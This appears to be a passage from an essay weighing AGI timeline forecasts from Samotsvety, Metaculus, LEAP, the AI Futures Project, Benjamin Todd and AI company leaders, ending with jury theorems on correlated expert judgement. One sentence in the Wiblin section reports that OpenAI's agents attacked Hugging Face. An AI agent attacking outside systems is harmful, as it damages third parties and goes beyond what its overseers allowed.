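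The two groups' forecasts differ 31-fold despite being made within three months of each other. The wording explains some of the difference, since a machine could pass Samotsvety's test years before Bostrom would call it AGI. Samotsvety also warns that members interested in AI may have been more likely to take part. The two groups were probably much closer before ChatGPT. In 2022, a very similar set of Samotsvety forecasters gave a 32% chance of AGI by late 2042, while the tournament superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would call a machine AGI by 2050.

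By January, Samotsvety's average forecast had reached roughly even odds of arrival by the early 2040s. The group attributes the change to more thinking, use of the newest systems, and news such as Microsoft's talks to invest billions more in OpenAI. Some members still gave weight to base rates like Davidson's, but most of the discussion had shifted to how AI might progress year by year.

### How the Metaculus date moved

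Metaculus lets anyone forecast and combines their forecasts. Its "general AI" question opened in August 2020 and closes in December 2199, so participants who expect a long wait may never be scored. The dates below come from 80,000 Hours, Hadshar, successive copies of Metaculus's *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), a copy kept by Longterm Wiki, and Metaculus's list of questions for July 2026.

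| Date of the forecast | Median for general AI | Middle half of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 50 years away | |
| October 2022 | 2040 | |
| About February 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 |
| About August 2025 | July 2032 | November 2027 to December 2041 |
| Late October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028 to June 2045 |
| March 2026 | September 2032 | |
| Late July 2026 | October 2032 | |

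Forecast AGI dates moved 40 years closer, and about 30 years of that shift came before the release of ChatGPT, though people often credit ChatGPT with the change. The forecasters were presumably reacting to earlier language models.

The forecast moved to later dates in 2025 partly because time passed without general AI arriving. In February 2025, it gave a 25% chance of general AI by October 2026. If we spread that chance evenly, about ten percentage points fall in the first eight months. After those months pass without general AI, the new median is the date at which the old curve reached 55%, some time in 2031. The passage of time therefore explains perhaps a year and a half of the three-year shift.

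Disappointment probably explains much of the rest. Wiblin recalls that by October 2025 reasoning models seemed to be generalising less than people had hoped, agents were too unreliable to use, and the public regarded GPT-5 as a flop. Yet GPT-5 was exactly on the trend in capabilities. Forecasters who moved their dates later because of GPT-5 were reacting to how far it fell short of its publicity, which isn't evidence that progress had slowed.

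The same arithmetic applies to the 2026 figures. If forecasters had learned nothing new after October 2025, their median would have drifted into 2034 by July 2026. It was October 2032 instead, so the year's news made their median more than a year earlier than it would otherwise have been, although the published date moved only eight months.

A second Metaculus question, on "weakly general AI", sets easier conditions, and its median date has barely changed since 2022 even though AI has improved enormously. The median was 2028 in October 2022, May 2027 in the mid-2025 copy of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), and August 2028 in July 2026. The remaining wait may depend partly on when someone runs the required tests on a single system.

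### What LEAP's medians imply

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, alongside a sample of the public. The institute asked about AGI in the panel's eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The experts gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, they gave a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, with a median of 2047 on the same assumption. The institute doesn't say in its summary whether it rewarded accuracy.

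Multiplying the 80% by each conditional chance gives an overall chance of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. It passes 50% only in the late 2050s.

These figures are approximate because the two medians may belong to different people. Here are three invented panellists:

| Panellist | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| B | 80% | 20% | 16% |
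| C | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 20% |

Multiplying the medians gives 40%, twice the true median of 20%. This method would be exact if panellists who thought AGI more likely also always expected it sooner. Real forecasters probably tend to think this way, so 40% shouldn't be far off, but confirming that would require their individual answers.

LEAP's panellists also rated AI on the Technological Richter Scale, which Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. On average, experts gave a 24% chance that AI would be at level 9 by 2040, alongside agriculture, and an 11% chance that it would reach level 10, alongside the rise of humans. Together, that is a 35% chance of something at least close to transformative AI, well above the 20% for AGI by 2039. Averages and medians aren't strictly comparable, but the gap also makes sense if some experts think AI could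 transform society without beating top professionals in every office occupation.

This was the first question that LEAP repeated. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the average expected level rose over nine months from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. More generally, superforecasters no longer stand out as much for their scepticism. In the 2022 tournament, their date for advanced AI was 14 years later than the experts', but on LEAP their date for AGI is three years earlier. The participants and definitions differed between the two, so this is only weak evidence that superforecasters have changed their minds more than experts have.

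LEAP's later waves have covered other subjects. The ninth, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, covered catastrophes, cybercrime and democratic backsliding. The tenth, described in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, covered possible benefits such as longer lives.

### Why the forecasts split in 2026

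The AI Futures Project is a small team whose members each publish their own forecast dates. The best known are Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, who has been a leading member of Samotsvety. Their main milestone is the automated coder, which they now define as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

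Lifland told the podcast AXRP (2026) that the dates in *AI 2027* were close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. They weren't an agreed team forecast, and Lifland's own median was then 2030, for a slightly stronger milestone. By December 2025 Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then gave medians of mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Lifland. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of the update pointed out that the new dates fell between the team's original ones and those of late 2025.

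Most of the reasons for the April change concern programming. METR's revised test suite showed faster growth, and new models, including Claude Opus 4.6, continued the trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. The team also cites the sudden popularity of coding agents. Revenue from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, passed $2.5 billion a year within nine months of its release.

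Some of the change was a matter of judgement. Kokotajlo had thought that an automated coder would need an 80% time horizon of three years. He lowered this to one year because Opus 4.6 impressed him, not because of any new measurement of the time horizon needed. The lower threshold takes 1.6 fewer doublings to reach, or about six months less at his new rate.

Later in 2026 the AI Futures Project again moved its dates slightly earlier and tried two more methods, one based on revenue and the other on uplift, the factor by which AI raises programmers' output. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is 2 today, assumes that the gain above 1 doubles every five months, and expects full automation when uplift reaches about 20. The gain would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If uplift today is instead 1.2, about the top of the range that METR found in its follow-up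 trial, full automation would take 33 months.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo more confident. But the team chose the inputs for each, and it admits in a footnote that its members may have subconsciously leaned towards dates they already believed. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, trusted the result less and lowered the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%.

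The team also clarified that its dates now assume companies will go as fast as technically feasible, so a deliberate slowdown would make the actual arrival later.

Metaculus's forecast may have moved less than AI Futures' in 2026 because the two cover different milestones. The most striking news of early 2026 was about coding agents, and an automated coder only has to code. A "general AI" on Metaculus also has to assemble a model car, and better coding agents help with that only indirectly. One person could consistently forecast an automated coder in 2028 and general AI in 2032, as Ana does with her three dates.

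### How accurate the forecasters have been

By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows how little chance participants had given to the AI results that actually happened:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
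| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

80,000 Hours adds that the superforecasters' predictions about growth in training compute have also proved wrong.

The experts gave each outcome in the table two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If the four outcomes were independent, the results would favour the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1. But the rapid improvement of language models drove all four, so about three to one is fairer.

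Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green technology, especially the experts. For example, the superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters seem to expect less change in general, which made their forecasts more accurate for hydrogen but less accurate for AI.

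Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but still didn't clearly beat extending the trend. The two rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities. Even so, the result is a reason to take METR's trend line seriously when forecasting the next year or two.

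LEAP's panellists have made the same kind of mistake. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on the hardest LiveCodeBench Pro programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The test set had only 15 problems, so a score of 33% means five correct answers. A reader noted that earlier models had already solved three of the 15 between them. The forecast was still badly wrong, but the jump in ability was smaller than it looks from the percentages.

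Experts surveyed in spring 2026 expected METR's 80% time horizon to rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That is a doubling about every seven months, close to METR's older trend. Before the survey closed, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The experts' median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028. If GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is a working week, as The Information reported, and the ratio between its 50% and 80% horizons is similar to Mythos's, its 80% horizon is already between seven and eight hours.

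Todd (2026) similarly concludes in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that almost everyone underestimated AI progress over the past 18 months, superforecasters and the public most of all.

The AI Futures Project has erred in the opposite direction. It grades *AI 2027* by comparing actual AI progress with what the scenario predicted for the same date. In April 2026 it put the real pace at roughly 65% of the scenario's, and later in the year at 70–90%, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. Kokotajlo uses 75%. At that pace, 20 months of the scenario take 27 months, and he calculates that the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. At 60%, the same 20 months take 33, and he calculates that it would arrive in early 2028.

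The rise from 65% to 75% doesn't prove that progress sped up, because the team dropped some older predictions about benchmarks and compute between the two gradings. The team also grades its own predictions, though it admits some clear misses. China has not consolidated its AI projects as the scenario said it would by mid-2026, and a survey measure of how much the public thinks about AI hasn't risen. More importantly, the grade covers only the part of the scenario that has already passed. Being nearly on schedule in 2026 is weak evidence for the later part, in which AI takes over research and progress becomes far faster.

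### From next year's events to AGI

Superforecasters showed their skill on questions with much shorter time horizons. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. Samotsvety likewise says its record comes mostly from questions settled within 12 months.

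Some of trained forecasters' skill should carry over to AGI. People who are used to being scored tend to define their terms, look for base rates and avoid claiming certainty. But they became good through scored practice, and they can't practice on earlier arrivals of AGI because there haven't been any. Habits that work for elections may even mislead them. For example, expecting things to stay roughly as they are scores well in most years but fails in the year when a large change happens.

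The tournament's better short-range forecasters didn't agree about the distant future. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions and their estimates of long-term risks, including those from AI. These estimates concerned catastrophe rather than the date of AGI, so the result doesn't bear directly on 2030. But it doesn't support the idea that we could find the right date by asking the forecasters with the best recent records.

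Forecasters' repeated underestimates of AI are more useful for similar questions. They are a good reason to expect next year's benchmark scores to be higher than forecasters predict, but much weaker evidence about distant dates such as LEAP's 2050. The same is true of the surveyed researchers' misses on particular tasks.

The next batch of tournament questions will resolve in 2030, including the one on whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. AI experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters gave it 1%, so a yes would favour the experts' forecast by nine to one, while a no would favour the superforecasters' forecast by only 99 to 91.

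## Benjamin Todd's reviews, other commentators and company leaders

Benjamin Todd has tried publicly to weigh forecasters whose predictions differ by decades. He co-founded 80,000 Hours, whose career advice covers work on reducing the risks from AI, and he has written about AGI since 2014. In March 2025 he published two reviews. In one he argued that AGI could arrive by 2030, and in the other he covered what five groups of experts expected. He has a stake in whether AGI is near, since that would make his organisation's advice more urgent, and he has said that his investments are heavily exposed to short timelines.

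### Five groups of experts

Todd's review of experts for 80,000 Hours gives the year by which each group saw a 25% chance of AGI, along with reasons to trust or doubt the group:

| Group | 25% chance of AGI by | Reasons for trust | Reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company leaders, January 2025 | 2026 | They see new models first and have been the most right recently | They want to raise money and have been too optimistic |
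| Published AI researchers, 2023 | About 2032 | They know the technology | Their answers were inconsistent, and they aren't trained forecasters |
| Metaculus, January 2025 | 2027 | Good record on near-term events | Interest in AI probably drew them to the question |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2047 | Good record on near-term events | They knew less about AI and answered before ChatGPT |
| Samotsvety, 2023 | About 2029 | Excellent record, and more knowledge of AI | They are even more likely to think AI matters |

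The date by which forecasters see a 25% chance of transformative AI is more useful than their median date for deciding whether to prepare. But company leaders seldom give probabilities, so the 2026 date for them seems to be Todd's interpretation of their remarks. Some of the groups also answered more than two years apart, and they had different events in mind.

Todd puts some weight on every group but gives no formula for combining them. He could rule out AGI by 2030 only by trusting the superforecasters and dismissing Samotsvety, and could be confident of it only by trusting the company leaders and dismissing most of the researchers. He finds a flaw in each group that could explain its answer, so he concludes that expert opinion can "neither rule out nor rule in" early AGI. He prefers to base his view on the causes of AI progress, such as compute and research staff.

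He uses his comparison with an aeroplane to argue that disagreement among experts is not a reason to do nothing. The 30% in it is the share of experts who expect the plane to explode, not the chance that it will. If those experts each put the chance at 50% and the others at 2%, the average would be about 16%, which is still far too high to board. The comparison assumes that the worried minority are about as competent as the rest.

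### What changed between the two versions

Todd updated his case for AGI by 2030 in October 2026. Much of the evidence had grown stronger, but the limits on growth had also come closer:

| | March 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents | They "already work a bit" | Many software engineers find them extremely useful |
| Revenue of leading AI companies | Over $10 billion a year | About $100 billion a year |
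| AI chips TSMC could make before it needs new factories | Five times as many | Twice as many |
| Rough odds | 50:50 between transformative AI by around 2030 and a slowdown | 40% fast, 30% medium, 30% other |
| How far the odds move from day to day | Between 30% and 80% | By 25 percentage points |

In the fast scenario, current trends roughly hold, AI helps at least a bit with its own development, and transformative AI arrives within a few years. In the medium scenario, progress starts to slow around 2029, but AI is by then close enough to automating coding that it does so in the early 2030s. Progress could then accelerate within a year, or AGI could take another three to ten years. The remaining 30% includes a long scenario, in which AI gets much better at clearly defined tasks but can't do the vaguer work that would transform the economy.

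The change from 50% to 40% probably reflects new categories rather than a loss of confidence, since Todd thinks he underestimated AI. The 2025 version had two main outcomes and no separate category for the early 2030s. The new version adds one, and it also assumes no major pause. The probabilities of the fast and medium scenarios add up to a 70% chance of transformative AI by the end of 2035 if there is no pause. 80,000 Hours says only that AGI by 2035 seems more likely than not. Todd also says that putting the chance of AGI before 2030 below 10% is clearly overconfident.

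He withdrew one piece of evidence outright. The 2025 article cited a paper reporting that an AI tool had made top materials scientists 80% more productive. MIT later investigated the paper and said it had no confidence in the data.

The new version also omits a calculation about slower growth. The 2025 version said that if compute and algorithmic efficiency each grew by 50% a year instead of threefold, a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take over 14 years instead of 2.5. Compounding both rates gives about seven years (9^2.5 is 243, and 2.25 reaches 243 after 6.8 years). The new version says two years of progress might take five to seven years, which is much closer to the arithmetic.

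Todd's revision also updates the sceptics' case, dropping objections that events have weakened. In 2025 he gave new research insights as the prime example of messy work that AI would struggle with. He removed that example after AI began to solve open problems in mathematics, and he also removed the worry that flawed benchmarks seriously overstated progress. He added the arguments that AI may need continual learning or years of real-world data, and gave more space to the possibility that governments will deliberately slow AI down. He kept the objection that AI will stay poor at long, vague projects.

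### Whether he picks his experts

Readers of the 2025 article objected most to its opening, which quoted Altman, Amodei and Hassabis on how close AGI was. One called this a weak start because company heads have a strong incentive to give short timelines, and pointed out that we don't ask tobacco executives whether tobacco is safe. Another thought Todd was inconsistent to discount the surveyed researchers because publishing AI papers doesn't make anyone a good forecaster, since running an AI company doesn't either. This reader thought Todd was giving more weight to the experts who agreed with him.

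Todd replied that he wouldn't defer to company leaders but wouldn't ignore them either, and that his argument didn't depend on them. He thought it was reasonable to ask carmakers how fast cars will be in five years. He discounted the superforecasters because they had answered in 2022, knew little about AI and had already made large errors about training compute. A reader pointed out that carmakers also gain from exaggerating.

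The charge applies more to the article than to the review of experts, where Todd counts a lack of forecasting expertise against both leaders and researchers. His conclusion in the review also holds without the leaders. The median of the five dates in his table is 2029, and without the leaders' date it falls between 2029 and 2032. But many people will read only the article, and its October 2026 version still opens with the same three men.

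Readers also objected in 2025 that the companies' own revenue forecasts seemed far too low for companies about to build AGI. They cited reports that OpenAI expected $100–120 billion in 2029 and Anthropic $34.5 billion in 2027. Todd suggested that OpenAI thought investors wouldn't believe anything higher. A reader reasonably asked why we should believe OpenAI's statements that AGI is near but not its revenue forecasts. The forecasts turned out to be too low. Wiblin puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at $47 billion in May 2026, already well above what it had expected for 2027. That removes the objection, but it doesn't show that Todd was right about OpenAI's motive, because the companies may simply have been surprised by their growth.

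The forum post *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* claims with certainty that AGI will not exist, or even be imminent, on that date. It cites low scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles, which most people find easy, everyday mistakes such as blaming an event in 2024 on one in 2025, and what seemed to be slow progress. AI systems have since done far better on such puzzles. The everyday mistakes are a real weakness, but they show what models couldn't do when tested, and ruling out AGI by 2030 requires evidence about how fast models will improve before then.

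### Scoring 18 months of forecasts

Many people had accused Todd of repeating company hype, so in October 2026 he compared his own and other people's forecasts with events. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) concludes that superforecasters and the public were furthest off, and that AI experts did better but still expected too little. For the most part, only company leaders expected too much, and only by a little. His rule of thumb is that what they said would happen in six months took six to 18.

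Todd had joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, so he had formal forecasts of his own to check, though he admits he made them in a hurry:

| Question | Todd's forecast | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 6 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
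| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% at the end of 2025 |
| Revenue of leading AI companies | $225 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion a year in July 2026 |

By Todd's count, three of the five results fall within the ranges he gave, although the time horizon and revenue questions run to the end of 2026. His forecasts for the other two, FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, were much too low. The Forecasting Research Institute reported a lower LiveCodeBench Pro score for GPT-5.2 than Todd did (33% rather than 53%), but that would also have beaten his forecast. Two misses out of five isn't strong evidence of a general bias. If, for illustration, these were 80% ranges, a forecaster with no bias would miss at least two of five about a quarter of the time.

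The projections in his 2025 article were a rougher test. He counts about three as on track and three or four as too slow. For instance, he projected that AI would do six-hour tasks by the end of 2026, but METR measured a horizon of at least 16 hours in May.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. At low scores, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees a score rise from 2% to 4% and expects the same two-point gain from 10% will forecast 12% instead of 20%.

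AI progressed faster in mathematics than nearly everyone expected. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd gave a 7% chance of this by December 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed a solution to one of those problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, though nobody had formally validated it when Todd wrote. He names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who had forecast such progress, and Marcus had called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

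These results depend heavily on the choice of questions. Most of the large errors concern mathematics and programming, where AI has improved fastest. Todd also reports that he and most other forecasters had rightly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and forecasters could not have underestimated AI's progress on questions where there had been little. A set with more questions about robots, hospitals or job losses would probably have made the cautious forecasters look better.

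In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania separates two predictions by people in the industry. They said AI would improve very fast, and they have clearly been right. They also said it would transform the world, and he asks where the economic growth and job losses are. Being right about the first prediction gives little support to the second, which is the one that matters for transformative AI.

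The claim that "almost everyone" underestimated progress is too strong for 2025 alone, and much of the underestimation comes from what happened in 2026. Epoch AI checked the median forecasts for 2025 from an earlier survey and found that they were mostly close. The forecast for FrontierMath was 40% by the end of the year, and the result was 40.7%. The forecasts were too low on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks (60% against 72.6%), and missed by 20 percentage points on Cybench, a test of hacking. The FrontierMath forecast was better than the one Todd made later for the end of 2026.

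Revenue is the best evidence that the result extends beyond benchmarks. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027*, which Todd counts among the most accurate forecasts overall, projected that the largest company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

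### Wiblin and Ord

Rob Wiblin, who hosts 80,000 Hours' podcast, has reviewed the state of the debate twice. His first review explained why people's timelines had grown longer during 2025, but it dated quickly. Programmers were already very enthusiastic about Claude Opus 4.5 by the time he published it, and Wiblin now says the review may be the worst-timed thing he has ever published. He notes that opinion about AI has swung up and down since 2021 somewhat independently of the technology.

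In his second review, recorded on 3 July 2026, he therefore takes the evidence piece by piece and finds most of it less decisive than it first looks. That review also went out of date quickly. Within weeks OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and by October OpenAI had published hundreds of mathematical results.

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks people should respond to the disagreement by adopting broad timelines, which spread their probability over many years, instead of arguing over a single date. His timelines are for when AI could take over from humanity, put half of all people permanently out of work, or double the world's rate of technological progress. A reader objected that these are different events and that people will argue for years about whether each has happened. Ord replied that a precise target, such as AI that can do 99% of remote jobs, has its own problem, because the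 date may depend on how hard the last few jobs are, which hardly matters for safety.

Even forecasters known for predicting early dates spread their probabilities over many years. On Ord's figures, Kokotajlo gives a 28% chance that transformative AI arrives during the current US presidential term, 35% for the next term, 13% for the one after and 24% for later. A plan that assumes transformative AI arrives before 2029 would therefore probably fail, even on Kokotajlo's forecast. Ord concludes that slow projects, such as founding an organisation or writing a book, are still worthwhile. If a book has a one-in-five chance of coming out too late, it keeps 80% of its expected value.

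In a reply to Ord, one commentator accepts most of this but still advises most people to concentrate on early arrival. He gives a 25% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and 50% within five. He argues that early arrival is riskier, that few people are preparing for it, and that it is easier to plan for a world that still resembles today's. He also thinks that work aimed at early arrival would be more useful if AI came late than work aimed at late arrival would be if AI came early.

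They disagree largely about how much more good a year's work does if AI arrives soon than if it arrives later. Someone who gives early arrival a 25% chance should concentrate on it only if work aimed at that scenario would do more than three times as much good. At 50%, any advantage is enough. Two people could therefore accept Ord's advice about uncertainty and still choose different careers.

### The dates company leaders give

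In January 2025 Altman said that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, and in July 2026 he said that we are already "in the singularity", according to 80,000 Hours. Neither remark gives a date that anyone could check. Amodei and Hassabis have been more specific:

| Who and when | What he said | Date this implies |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, autumn 2024 | AGI could come in as little as 10 years | 2034 or later |
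| Hassabis, January 2025 | Probably three to five years | 2028 to 2030 |
| Hassabis, June 2026 | "Only a few years" | About 2029, if a few means three |
| Amodei, January 2025 | Powerful capabilities in two to three years | 2027 to early 2028 |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Better than people at essentially everything within a few years, if the trend holds | About 2029, on the same reading |

Critics suspect that these dates will keep receding, as Elon Musk's did for self-driving cars. One reader recalled that Musk had promised full autonomy within about a year almost every year since 2015. Hassabis doesn't fit that pattern so far. At the end of 2024 he moved his date several years earlier, and it has stayed roughly the same since, so the wait he describes has been getting shorter. Amodei is harder to judge. In 2023 he was already talking about two or three years, but for a much easier target,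 and his 2026 statement describes something more capable than his 2025 one did.

Anthropic also gave a date in recommendations it sent to the White House in March 2025, which Redwood Research quotes in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* The company said it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology and engineering. Redwood Research reports that Jack Clark confirmed in September 2025 that Anthropic still held roughly this view, though the post is sceptical of the forecast. The results in mathematics make the forecast look less far-fetched than it did, but Nobel-level work in most disciplines would require much more.

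Todd's rule of thumb gives a rough adjustment to the early 2027 date, which was about two years away when Anthropic sent its recommendations. If predicted events take between one and three times as long as leaders say, powerful AI would arrive between early 2027 and early 2031. But the rule comes from predictions over a few months, and it assumes the event will eventually happen.

### How their predictions have turned out

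In March 2025 Amodei made his most famous failed prediction, that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He later claimed this was "absolutely true" at Anthropic, then qualified it with "on many teams". Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimates that AI wrote more like 50% of merged code, the code that goes into the company's products and systems. Counting scripts that staff ran once and threw away might bring the share closer to 90%, but few people would have understood the prediction that way.

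Some defend Amodei by reading his prediction as being only about Anthropic. A contributor to the forum thread *Dario Amodei* doubts that this helps him, because they would expect AI to write a larger share of the code at companies doing routine work. The contributor still thinks Amodei was probably wrong. By mid-2026, over a year after the prediction, Anthropic said that Claude was writing 80% of its code, still short of the predicted 90%. Even at his own company, then, Amodei was about right on the direction but far off on the timing.

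Altman expected agents to join the workforce in 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this as a miss, but Todd points out that coding agents became extremely useful just a few months later. In mid-2025 Altman wrote that 2026 would probably bring systems able to produce new insights, and that looks correct given the year's results in mathematics. Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 was wrong.

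The ledger gives a harsher overall picture, with one hit in five settled forecasts as of September 2026. It doesn't name its authors, and it sets out to collect the loudest predictions, which are likely to be the most extreme. One of the four misses is an old forecast by Geoffrey Hinton, who is not a company head, that AI would make radiologists obsolete. The ledger is good evidence that bold predictions tend to fail on their stated dates, but it doesn't show how accurate company leaders are in general.

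### What they know and what they want

Company leaders see new models months before the public does, and METR's recent assessment of Anthropic relied heavily on data about models that the company hadn't released. Early access would explain why leaders did fairly well over the periods that Todd scored. It helps much less with forecasts for 2030, because the models that will matter then don't exist yet. Leaders have to extrapolate like everyone else, though they have better data on how fast the latest models are improving.

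They also gain from sounding optimistic. Companies that spend far ahead of their revenue need investors, and a short timeline helps attract them. Zvi, in *AI #192*, reports that Anthropic has filed to go public and has arranged $63 billion of debt to pay for chips. Anthropic also gave its official date in a document asking the US government to adopt particular policies, and almost any request sounds more urgent if Nobel-level AI is two years away.

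A forecast is less informative when the forecaster has a motive to make it, though it may still be true. Suppose a leader would say "a few years" 95% of the time if AGI were near, and 80% of the time if it weren't. A listener who thought there was a 40% chance that AGI was near should raise that to only about 44% after hearing the leader say it. A statement that went against the leader's interests would be stronger evidence.

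Formal statements to investors are better evidence than interviews because US law penalises companies for misleading investors. Zvi notes that what Anthropic tells investors differs from the rest of its rhetoric.

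## When agreement among experts is evidence

When many informed people give the same answer, their agreement can be a reason to believe it. The reason is stronger if they would have been unlikely to agree on a wrong answer. For example, two witnesses who saw a car from opposite sides of the street and both say it was blue are better evidence than twenty people who heard the colour from one witness.

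### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved the best-known result in favour of trusting a majority. It concerns a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. It assumes that every member has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that the members' errors are independent. As the group grows, its majority becomes more likely to be right, and the probability approaches certainty. If each member is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 75% of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 about 98%. But if each member is right less than half the time, a larger group makes the majority less likely to be right. When each member is right 40% of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

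Errors are independent if learning that one member is wrong doesn't change the probability that another is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains why a secret ballot doesn't guarantee this. Voters who never meet may still have read the same evidence, learned the same methods or sat in the same overheated room. If one of them gets the answer wrong, the evidence is more likely to have been misleading, so the others are more likely to be wrong too.

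*Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) gives examples of this problem of common causes. In one, jurors see more good in a defendant when the weather is sunny. The weather makes their verdicts agree more often than the facts of the case would, although no juror has influenced another. In another, a team of doctors relies on a single pregnancy test, which gives a false negative. Nearly every doctor will reach the wrong answer, and asking more doctors won't help.

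They therefore distinguish easy problems, where the evidence and circumstances lead most people to the truth, from hard problems, where they mislead most people. Suppose that 80% of problems are easy, and that people are right 75% of the time on easy problems and 25% of the time on hard ones:

| Who decides | Right on easy problems | Right on hard problems | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 75% | 25% | 65% |
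| Majority of 11 | 97% | 3% | 78% |
| Majority of a huge group | Nearly 100% | Nearly 0% | 80% |

The problem is easy 80% of the time, so the majority can't be right more often than that, however large the group. You also can't tell from the size of the majority whether the problem is easy or hard, because about three quarters of a large group will agree in both cases, and on a hard problem they will agree on the wrong answer.

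Dietrich and Spiekermann give a reason to expect more easy problems than hard ones. Anyone who noticed that they were usually wrong could start reversing their opinions. But people can notice this only if they learn whether their judgements were right, and long-range forecasters may have to wait decades.

Adding less knowledgeable people can also make a group less accurate. Suppose a specialist who is right 90% of the time forms a committee with two people who are each right 60% of the time. The committee's majority is right only 79% of the time, even if all three err independently.

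### How many independent judgements a group is worth

With dates and other quantities, people usually average the answers instead of voting. Suppose that n experts are equally reliable, that each one's error has variance σ², and that the errors of any two experts have correlation ρ. The error of their average then has variance

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

If the experts were fully independent, the average of m of them would have an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judgements:

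m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived this result in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. As n grows, m approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it, because each expert's error can be split into a private part and a part that everyone shares. Averaging makes the private parts cancel, but the shared part, which accounts for a fraction ρ of the variance, stays the same however many experts take part.

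| Correlation between errors | 5 experts count as | 20 experts | 100 experts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

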